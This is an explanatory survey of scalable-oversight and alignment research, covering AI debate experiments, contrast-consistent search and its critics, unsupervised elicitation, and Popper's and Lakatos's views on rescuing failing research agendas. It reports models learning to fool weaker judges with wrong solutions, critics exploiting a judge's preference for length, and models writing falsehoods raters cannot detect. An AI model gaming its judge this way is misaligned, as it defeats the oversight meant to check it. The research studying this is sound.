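AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy picked the most persuasive. Human judges, who again could not read the story, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

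In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters and AI judges on nine tasks. On three, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. On the other six, which included mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. On the tasks with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than unaided, but every judge did better still when it could read the article. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped one judge slightly, made no significant difference to another and made two worse.

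These studies differ in almost every auxiliary choice:

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1 | 2 | Up to the judge; 2.7 on average | 3 | 3 |
| Debaters | Professional writers | Professional writers | Mostly competitive debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | Gemini 1.5 Pro, best of 4 drafts |
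| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters | 21 selected people; AI models | AI models |
| What the judge could read | Whole story, for 90 seconds | Whole story, for 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only | Quotations only on three tasks, everything on six |
| Quotation tool | Excerpts linked to the story | Excerpts from the story | Software marks genuine quotations | Software checks quotations | Software checks quotations on three tasks |
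| Compared with | Story and excerpts without arguments; story alone | Story and excerpts without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy; no help | Consultancy; no help; reading the article |

### The comparison changed too

Consultancy is a low bar, as Kenton's team acknowledged, because the expert is wrong so often. Let p be the share of questions on which the expert argues for the correct answer. Let h be the judge's accuracy on those questions and d the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then:

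```
accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × d
```

Suppose that h is 0.9 and d is 0.5. With p fixed at 0.5, the judge's accuracy is 0.70. But an AI system in ordinary use would choose its own answer. On Kenton's text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the AI expert chose correctly 84% of the time, and with p at 0.84 the same judge's accuracy is 0.84. A debate format with an accuracy of 0.78 would be more accurate than consultancy with p at 0.5 and less accurate than consultancy with p at 0.84.

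Kenton's team ran this comparison, letting the consultant or one of the debaters choose which answer to defend. In this setup, consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate on the tasks with a hidden article. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. Supervision matters most in those cases, so comparing average accuracy may understate debate's value.

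The choice of comparison matters even within the first study of 2022. On the half of the questions described above, judges who had the story, excerpts and arguments scored 3.7 points higher than judges who had only the story, but 1.6 points lower than judges who had the story and excerpts. If the team had left out that last group, it might have reported that debate helps.

Neither Michael's nor Khan's team gave human judges the quotations from both sides without the arguments. Khan's team tried this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and it was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The arguments mainly helped the debater defending the wrong answer. This is the same pattern as in 2022, even though Khan's study is one of the main successes for debate.

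The later results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the teams asked different questions. Parrish's team asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the best evidence for both sides and can search the text. Michael's and Khan's teams asked whether two opposed experts inform a judge better than one unreliable expert does.

### Testing the explanations one at a time

The 2022 explanation that researchers have tested most thoroughly is that debates had too few turns, and it has held up badly. The two-turn study was one test. In another, Khan's team ran debates of up to six rounds with AI judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. Kenton's team cut debates from three turns to one and found no significant effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that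 judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

These results also raise a doubt about the core idea. If both sides speak at the same time and only once, neither can refute the other, so when one round works as well as three, the judge may be benefiting from hearing both sides rather than from refutation. But most of this evidence comes from AI judges. In Michael's study, a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, so people may make better use of replies.

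Training against an opponent may also improve a model's arguments, even if the judge never reads a reply. The 2024 study of self-play compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants for opposite answers. When each side gets only one turn, the judge sees the same format in both. Judges were still more accurate with models that had trained by debating, which suggests that competition had made their arguments more informative.

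Michael's team suggested that their study succeeded where Parrish's had not because the debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and the story was hidden from them. Khan's team tested the effect of questions with human judges and found the same accuracy with or without them. Quotations can't explain the difference between 2022 and 2023 either, since the 2022 judges also had excerpts from the story.

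The debaters' skill is a better-supported explanation. In Khan's study, human judges were less accurate when they saw debates between weaker models. Lack of skill could also explain why debate didn't help judges in Michael's study when GPT-4 was the debater, since it repeated itself and quoted less useful evidence than people did. Skill is a weaker explanation for the 2022 result, because raters gave the arguments and rebuttals in the two-turn study more than 7 out of 10 on average, and none of the later studies put better debaters into the original set-up.

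The remaining difference, that the later studies hid the text from judges, is probably the most important. If judges can learn more by skimming a story than by reading two partisan accounts of it, they have little reason to rely on the accounts. Khan's team found no gain from debate when judges had the same information as the debaters, even when Claude 2 judged debates between copies of the more capable GPT-4. But none of these studies changed only whether the judge could read the story while keeping the questions, debaters and human judges the same. Hiding the text also differs from repairing a fault such as a software bug, because it makes the task harder for an unaided judge and so gives debate more room to help.

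### Debate with nothing hidden

Experiments in 2026 made the comparison fairer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the first model still defends the solution it chose, but without a critic.

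In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In one of the pairings where debate didn't help, reviewed samples of correct verdicts showed that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one.

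This result is better evidence for the core idea than a win over consultancy, because the critic responds to a specific solution and the judge could in principle find the error alone. It also shows that debate can help when no text is hidden from the judge. Yet removing all later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single criticism. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can resist a debater who has to defend a falsehood.

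Debate's adversarial format may not suit every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

A study can also compare judges' answers after a debate with their own earlier opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did this with claims about COVID-19, keeping the scientific sources from the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison but used no hidden text. It collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028),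 while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The gain is less impressive than it looks. The team had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the judges in the debate condition began with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Merely doubting their first answer could have produced about half of the improvement. Accuracy on related claims that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed significance.

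All these experiments measured how well a judge does with a given set of arguments, whereas the original proposal was to train AI systems through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. The model learned both to write solutions and to criticize them, and a weaker model decided which side won. In the comparison condition, the same judge rewarded solutions without seeing any criticism.

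Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Debate reached 74.7%, closing about 45% of that gap. When the team weakened the judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but adding a rebuttal offset this. Extra turns, which had done little for judges reading finished debates, may therefore help in training.

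The success depended especially on one auxiliary choice, a 150-word limit on each criticism. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton's team thinks debate training will probably end this way unless researchers restrict the players. A team that had left out the limit would have seen debate fail, and could have blamed either the missing limit or the idea that lies are easier to refute than to sustain.

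## Can a proof show that the core idea is at fault?

Researchers could dispute what the failures of sparse autoencoders and debate showed, because a failed experiment can always be blamed on its setup. A mathematical proof requires no training run, so it might test the core idea directly. Critics offered such a proof against contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model "knows" without labelled examples.

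### How contrast-consistent search works

A language model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to write falsehoods the raters can't detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking for the truth in a model's activations instead of its output. An ordinary linear probe would need examples labelled true or false, and people can't label questions they can't answer. The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), instead uses the logical constraint that the answer to a clear question can't be both "Yes" and "No".

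1. Turn each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Apply a linear probe that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number, p(x), is meant to be the probability that text x is true.
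4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

```
consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
confidence  = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²
loss        = average of (consistency + confidence) over all questions
```

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, so the confidence term rewards pushing one of the two towards zero. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and chooses "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns's team scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one.

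CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The team also tried to mislead one model, UnifiedQA, by starting its prompts with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The core idea was that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, a search for features with these properties should find truth, or at least a short list of features that includes it.

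### Zero loss without knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be any such feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h:

```
consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0
confidence  = [min(h, 1 − h)]²     = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
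answer      = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h
```

For example, let h be 1 if the question contains a digit:

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are whales fish? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

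This probe gets two of the four questions right, and would still get two right if we swapped "Yes" and "No". Its loss is zero, just like that of a probe that answers all four correctly. In fact, the loss is zero for all 16 possible ways to answer four yes-or-no questions.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar's team proved a second theorem, which covers any trained probe and any list of answers. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, the team replaced p with 1 − p for both texts. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 either way. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1, so the team used a corrected version that rewards both equally. With that correction, the altered probe has exactly the same loss as the original and gives every answer on the list.

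### What tuning can and can't change

The proof doesn't depend on the learning rate, dataset or model size. A better optimizer might bring the loss closer to its minimum, but probes that give wrong answers also reach that minimum. Someone who claims that a low loss identifies knowledge therefore can't defend the claim by blaming the experimental setup.

But the proof assumes that the probe can be any function of the text, while CCS uses a linear one. To follow the digit feature, a probe must give a high score to the "Yes" text if the question contains a digit and to the "No" text if it doesn't. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations contain a direction for that combination of digit and last word. Subtracting the averages in step 2 removes the direction for the last word, but not necessarily the one for the combination. Truth is also a combination of this kind, because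 whether "Yes" makes a text true depends on the question, so more thorough subtraction is not an obvious remedy.

At least one language model represents such arbitrary combinations. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a test by a sceptic who expected to find none. The test used statements about cities that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and either did or did not contain the word "not". In Llama 2 13B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, though the model had no obvious use for this information. Restricting CCS to linear probes is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

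Even if the wrong probes exist, training might find the right one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution rather than another equally good one. These can vary with the prompt, the optimizer and the model. A defender of CCS can therefore add the auxiliary hypothesis that truth is usually the most prominent feature, and so the one that training finds. An experiment can refute this hypothesis, but the proof can't because it shows only that the wrong probes exist.

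### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar's team tested it by adding other features to the data. In most of the main experiments, they used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary prompts about film reviews, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The team then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified which word had been added with 100% accuracy.

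The next distractor was more realistic. Each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, who thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, but it didn't include her opinion on the text itself. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, while accuracy on other topics remained fairly high.

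A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the search failed even though the correct answers were present in the activations.

Unlike the proof, these results depend on the setup. In a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times, and the anti-capitalist prompt had little effect. Burns's team also trained each probe ten times and kept the version with the lowest loss, while Farquhar's team reported all 50 probes. The lowest-loss probes might have done better than the rest, although the second theorem gives no reason to expect it. The planted words show that another feature can be more prominent than truth, but not how often this happens in ordinary data.

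The critics also had to explain why CCS had worked in 2022. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed on more questions than their accuracies would predict. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. The early success therefore seems to have come mostly from the paired texts, which makes it weak evidence for the core idea.

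### Replies and repairs

Burns had foreseen part of the problem. A model might represent what people believe as well as what is true, and both would be consistent. But Burns expected a model to have only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which was the model's own knowledge. The proof does not refute this expectation, because it shows that countless features could satisfy the loss, not that a model represents that many prominently.

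Farquhar's team disagreed, arguing that a model can better predict internet text if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. The team did not count such features, so this is a plausible argument rather than a finding.

Another defence, raised in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, is that truth is a "basic" feature that is useful to models, and that such features are more prominent than accidental combinations. This might keep a probe from learning whether a question contains a digit. It is less likely to keep a probe from learning Alice's opinions, since tracking what a character believes is also useful to a model.

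Other researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each separately, to weaken distracting features before the search begins. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrites CCS as a problem with an exact solution. That should eliminate the differences between runs from different random starts, but the solution can still be the wrong feature.

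### A different objective

The broader aim, to draw out what a model knows without human labels, survived CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper that Burns co-wrote, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM works on a whole set of true-or-false labels at once and looks for the set with the highest score:

```
score = α × (sum of log P(each label | its text and all the other labels))
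        − (number of contradictions)
```

The first part, mutual predictability, is high if the model can infer each label from the rest. The second penalizes contradictions, such as labeling as correct two different answers to the same sum. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

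| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

(On the first two tasks the labels in the last column are the benchmark's correct answers; on the third they come from single annotators, who make mistakes.)

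The team presents mutual predictability as its answer to Farquhar's criticism, and the zero-loss proof does not carry over to it. Labels assigned to the texts by coin toss would score low, because the model could not predict one label from the others. But labels can be predictable without being true. A model could probably work out from examples that "true" means "contains a digit", or "Alice agrees".

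It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new objective. CCS trained only a probe, while ICM's labels were used to fine-tune the whole model. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher involved in follow-up work reported that techniques like CCS did about as well as a version of ICM that used probes. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compared ICM with simpler methods to find out which parts of ICM matter. One of the simpler methods, which repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier answers, produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

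ICM is known to fail when the concept researchers want is not already prominent in the model. In one test, it had to label which of two poems was better according to an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Researchers who use ICM have to hope that the concept it finds is the one they want.

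### Tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on several methods, including CCS, PCA and the repeated prompting just described. They added distractors to maths problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that the loss depends on how prominent the distractor is to the model.

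They also used real political statements, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. No one had planted the political leaning, so this case is more natural than "Banana" and "Shed".

Other tests removed conditions that held in earlier benchmarks. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training data were safe, the unsupervised methods were poor at identifying malicious ones. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, the methods' predictions were about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some cases but not reliably.

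Canavan's team did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so a defender of ICM can still say that the full version would have done better. The team also warns more generally that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. In those cases, a probe that had learned political leaning would look the same as one that had learned the truth.

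Work on the agenda continues with *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applies ICM to moral judgement. On the optimistic side, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this family succeed when the probabilities the model assigned before the new training closely approximate the process that generated the data. This premise is another auxiliary hypothesis, and it is hard to check on questions that people can't answer.

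### How far the proof reaches

A failure can lie in the implementation, the method or the agenda. The proof bears most directly on the method, and on only one part of it, the loss. It refutes the claim that a low CCS loss is enough to identify knowledge. If that claim is the core idea, the core idea is wrong, and no change to the setup can fix it.

CCS as a whole also includes paired texts, a linear probe and a particular model, and it could still find the truth wherever truth happens to be prominent. But the proof removes the theoretical reason to expect this, and the planted distractors show that it can't be relied on. Anyone defending CCS now has to defend a different core idea, that truth is both consistent and unusually prominent. Ordinary experiments can test that idea, but they depend on auxiliary hypotheses.

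*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity that comes from the data rather than the loss. If researchers fit a truth probe only to examples in which the model complies with its instructions, the probe can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model was told to give. The probe may then fail even though another linear probe could still recover the truth from the activations. A proof that one kind of evidence can't identify the truth doesn't show that the truth is missing from the model's activations, or that other evidence would fail too.

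The critics of CCS made a similar distinction. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be of direct help in aligning AI systems, but only about 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. Their case against these methods in general is a conjecture that a simulated character's beliefs could pass any consistency test that a model's own knowledge would pass. A method that looks for something other than consistency might avoid this objection.

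## When do added auxiliary hypotheses make a research agenda unfalsifiable?

After critics proved that the CCS loss can't identify knowledge, the method's defenders could still suppose that truth is unusually prominent in a model's activations. A single rescue hypothesis like this may well be right. But a research agenda outlasts any one method, and its supporters can keep adding such hypotheses until it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the agenda's core idea. Philosophers of science disagree about how to tell when that has happened.

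### Popper's rule

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Duhem's problem threatens this criterion, because a failed prediction refutes a theory only if the auxiliary hypotheses used to derive the prediction are true. Maher points out in the lecture slides *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses* that we could establish the auxiliaries only by induction, which Popper didn't accept. Popper therefore added a rule that scientists may blame an auxiliary hypothesis only if they replace it with one that makes the whole system more testable.

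The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's own examples. The astronomers who explained the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet obeyed the rule, because observers could use their hypothesis to work out where to look. Marxists had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, beginning in the most developed economies, and they broke the rule when it survived. They could blame counter-revolutionaries without saying which actions had saved it or what to expect next. In Popper's view, Marxism began as a science but stopped being one, so a theory's scientific standing depends partly on how its supporters respond to failure.

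### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this rule asked too much of individual theories. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk, Lakatos (1973) said that scientists "have thick skins" and often set aside an anomaly they can't explain. He thought some Newtonians would have been as unable as some Marxists to say what would make them give up their theory. He also argued that every major theory has faced contrary evidence from the start. Newton's theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it, and the physicist Walter Kaufmann reported a refutation of Einstein's relativity within a year of its publication.

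Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, which are similar to agendas. A programme has a "hard core" that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust. It also has problem-solving methods that help them decide what to adjust next. For example, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians knew to look for another body pulling on it.

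The protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses is easy to adjust. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1970) imagined a thread that should break under any weight above one pound but holds two. Someone who wants to keep the law that overloaded threads break can say that a hidden magnet held the weight up, that damp had strengthened the thread, that the scales were wrong, or that this was a "superthread", which never breaks. The damp-thread hypothesis implies that the thread will break once it is dry, but the superthread hypothesis has no implications for other threads unless someone can recognize a superthread before loading it.

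Lakatos would allow any of these changes as long as it leads to the discovery of new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* divides this condition into two requirements. Each new version of the theory must predict something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and some of those predictions must turn out to be true. A programme that meets both requirements is progressive, and one that doesn't is degenerating. Lakatos's favourite success was the comet whose return Edmond Halley calculated from a short stretch of its path, and which came back seventy-two years later. Marxism, by contrast, made bold predictions that failed, and then made hardly any.

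Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact also supports a programme if nobody designed the programme to explain it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades, but Einstein had built general relativity to solve other problems, so its explanation of the orbit still counted in its favour. Researchers apply the same principle when they give a steering method more credit for working on forums its developers had not used for tuning.

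Lakatos conceded that under this standard, a brilliant group of scholars, with a rich society to pay for a few well-planned tests, might find confirmed predictions for almost any programme, however fantastic. A large AI company can pay for many tests. If one agenda needed ten attempts to get five confirmed predictions and another needed five hundred, the two are not equally progressive, and readers can't compare them without knowing about the failed attempts.

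### No date for giving up

Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may degenerate before its members should leave it, because young programmes can take decades to produce anything. In the radio talk he denied offering "instant rationality" and said that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as its members keep its record public.

His friend Paul Feyerabend argued that this left Lakatos with two bad options. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, and funders must stop paying for them, the rule will end some programmes that would have recovered. If nobody has to do anything, the rule is hard to tell apart from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or funders about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feyerabend compared this to a police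 force that may call people criminals but never arrest them, and describes the problem as still open.

Feyerabend was right that a degenerating research programme can overtake its rival. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the environmental programme for explaining group differences in IQ scores was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores between one generation and the next, which heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

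But an appraisal can help a funder decide without dictating the decision, as a weather forecast helps a sailor. Lakatos's reply leaves out the other things a funder needs to know, such as the cost of continuing and what the money could achieve if spent on other agendas.

### Why an ad hoc hypothesis can be reasonable

Bayesians have no rule against adding hypotheses after a failure. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that "ad hoc" is just a label for a hypothesis that was improbable beforehand but makes the awkward result very likely. The proposed planets Neptune and Vulcan both fit that description. Another example came after an experiment appeared to contradict the theory that light travels through an ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the result. Popper complained that this merely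 restored agreement between theory and experiment. Gershman distinguishes good ad hoc hypotheses from bad ones only by how probable they were beforehand and how well they account for the evidence.

By Strevens's formula, which Gershman uses, an idea that was very probable before a failure can still be more likely true than false after it, so its defenders can reasonably protect it with auxiliary hypotheses and look for a fault in the setup. Newtonians had earned such confidence in their theory with two centuries of successful predictions. Few ideas in alignment research have a comparable record.

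Gershman also points out that the formula assumes failure was certain if the idea is right and the setup is bad. Some flaws in a setup make failure only more likely. Suppose the idea has a 0.5 chance of being right, the setup has a 0.6 chance of being adequate, and the suspected bug would have hidden the gain only half the time. After the failure, the idea's probability falls to 0.17, compared with 0.29 if the bug were certain to hide the gain. People may overlook this difference because they prefer causes that always work. In one experiment Gershman describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time inferred that something else was blocking it. Researchers with a noisy result may likewise look for a hidden defect when chance is enough to explain it.

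But the Bayesian account has a gap. "Something was wrong with the setup" is probable before almost any difficult experiment, and it fits a failure perfectly. It is therefore an excellent hypothesis by both of Gershman's standards, even though it is the kind of excuse Popper wanted to forbid. We can see its flaw only by asking what it predicts about the next experiment.

### The price of a rescue

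Suppose that a core idea still has a probability of 0.5 after several failures. Its defenders propose another experiment and make three claims about it. Demonstrations will teach the model what stories did not, a new test is sensitive enough to detect the effect, and a model ten times larger can carry the lesson over into its actions. If the idea is right, each claim has an independent probability of 0.5. The probability that the idea and all three claims are true is then:

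```
0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625
```

Proposing an explanation for the failure doesn't make the idea less likely to be true, so its probability is still 0.5. The complete account, which combines the idea with the three claims, has a probability of 0.0625. Anyone who says "the idea is right, and this is why it failed" is asserting the complete account, and their confidence in it should be no higher than 0.0625.

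Now suppose the defenders say only that some setup will work. If the idea is right, this is almost certain, say 0.98, so the idea and the rescue together have a probability of 0.49. But the defenders haven't said which setup will work. If a hundred are equally plausible, the next experiment has about half a per cent chance of success.

| | Three specific claims | "Some setup will work" |
|---|---|---|
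| Probability of the idea and the rescue together | 0.0625 | 0.49 |
| Chance that the next experiment succeeds | 0.0625 | 0.005 |
| Probability of the idea and the rescue after it fails | 0 | 0.487 |

(The table assumes that the experiment succeeds only if the account behind it is correct.)

The specific account has a low prior probability and a single experiment can refute it, whereas the open-ended account starts out almost certain and the failure barely lowers its probability. Popper thought scientists should prefer claims that run a greater risk of refutation, even though such claims are less probable. His view is consistent with Bayes' theorem, which the defenders can use to work out how much to believe an account, but not how much they would learn by testing it.

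Refuting the specific account lowers the probability of the idea itself only from 0.5 to 0.47, because the experiment was never likely to work. If the idea's defenders honestly propose three new claims of the same quality after each failure, its probability falls to 0.21 after ten failures and to 0.06 after twenty. Repeatedly adding specific claims therefore can't protect a false idea forever.

The open-ended rescue can also be falsified if the list of a hundred setups is fixed. The joint probability of the rescue and the idea is 0.32 after fifty setups have failed and zero after all hundred have. The rescue becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders add a new setup to the list for every one that fails. Critics can test for this by asking the defenders for the list in advance and what they will conclude if every setup on it fails.

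### When psychologists tested the excuse

Psychologists have carried out a large test of a rescue hypothesis. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated many published experiments and often found much smaller effects than the original researchers had. Some critics blamed the replications, arguing that the replicators had not followed expert advice about the designs and had tested too few people.

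*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this excuse on ten replications whose designs the original authors had questioned before anyone collected data. The excuse should have been among the most likely to hold in these cases. Only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant result. Ebersole and colleagues revised the procedures, sent them to experts for formal review before starting, and then ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories with large samples.

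They measured each effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Version | Median r |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications, 2015 | 0.11 |
| Old procedures, repeated in several laboratories | 0.04 |
| Revised procedures, after expert review | 0.05 |

If poor procedures had hidden the effects, the revised versions should have come much closer to 0.37. Small samples didn't hide large effects either, since the old procedures gave an even weaker result with more people. When the team combined all the evidence, including the original studies, the median effect was 0.07, and the effects were on average 78% smaller than first reported.

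In Lakatos's terms, the critics' excuse met the first requirement, because it predicted something new, but failed the second, because the prediction was not confirmed. The critics deserve credit for making a complaint specific enough to be tested. Someone could still say that the original participants were different, or that people have changed since. But fewer excuses remain, and since the combined estimates for the ten effects all lie between 0 and 0.15, there is little reason to look for more. The result covers only ten studies, chosen because their designs were in dispute, so it does not show that procedures never matter.

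The design would suit disputes about training methods. A method's inventors would approve a revised setup before the experiment, and the researchers would run it alongside the old one. If only the revised setup produced a gain, the inventors would have been right about the fault. If neither setup produced a gain, the inventors would find it harder to blame the revised one, because they had approved it.

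### Has ambitious interpretability degenerated?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, and its most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim, though it did not claim to have refuted its old agenda. It turned instead to problems whose solution would soon help with the safety of advanced AI.

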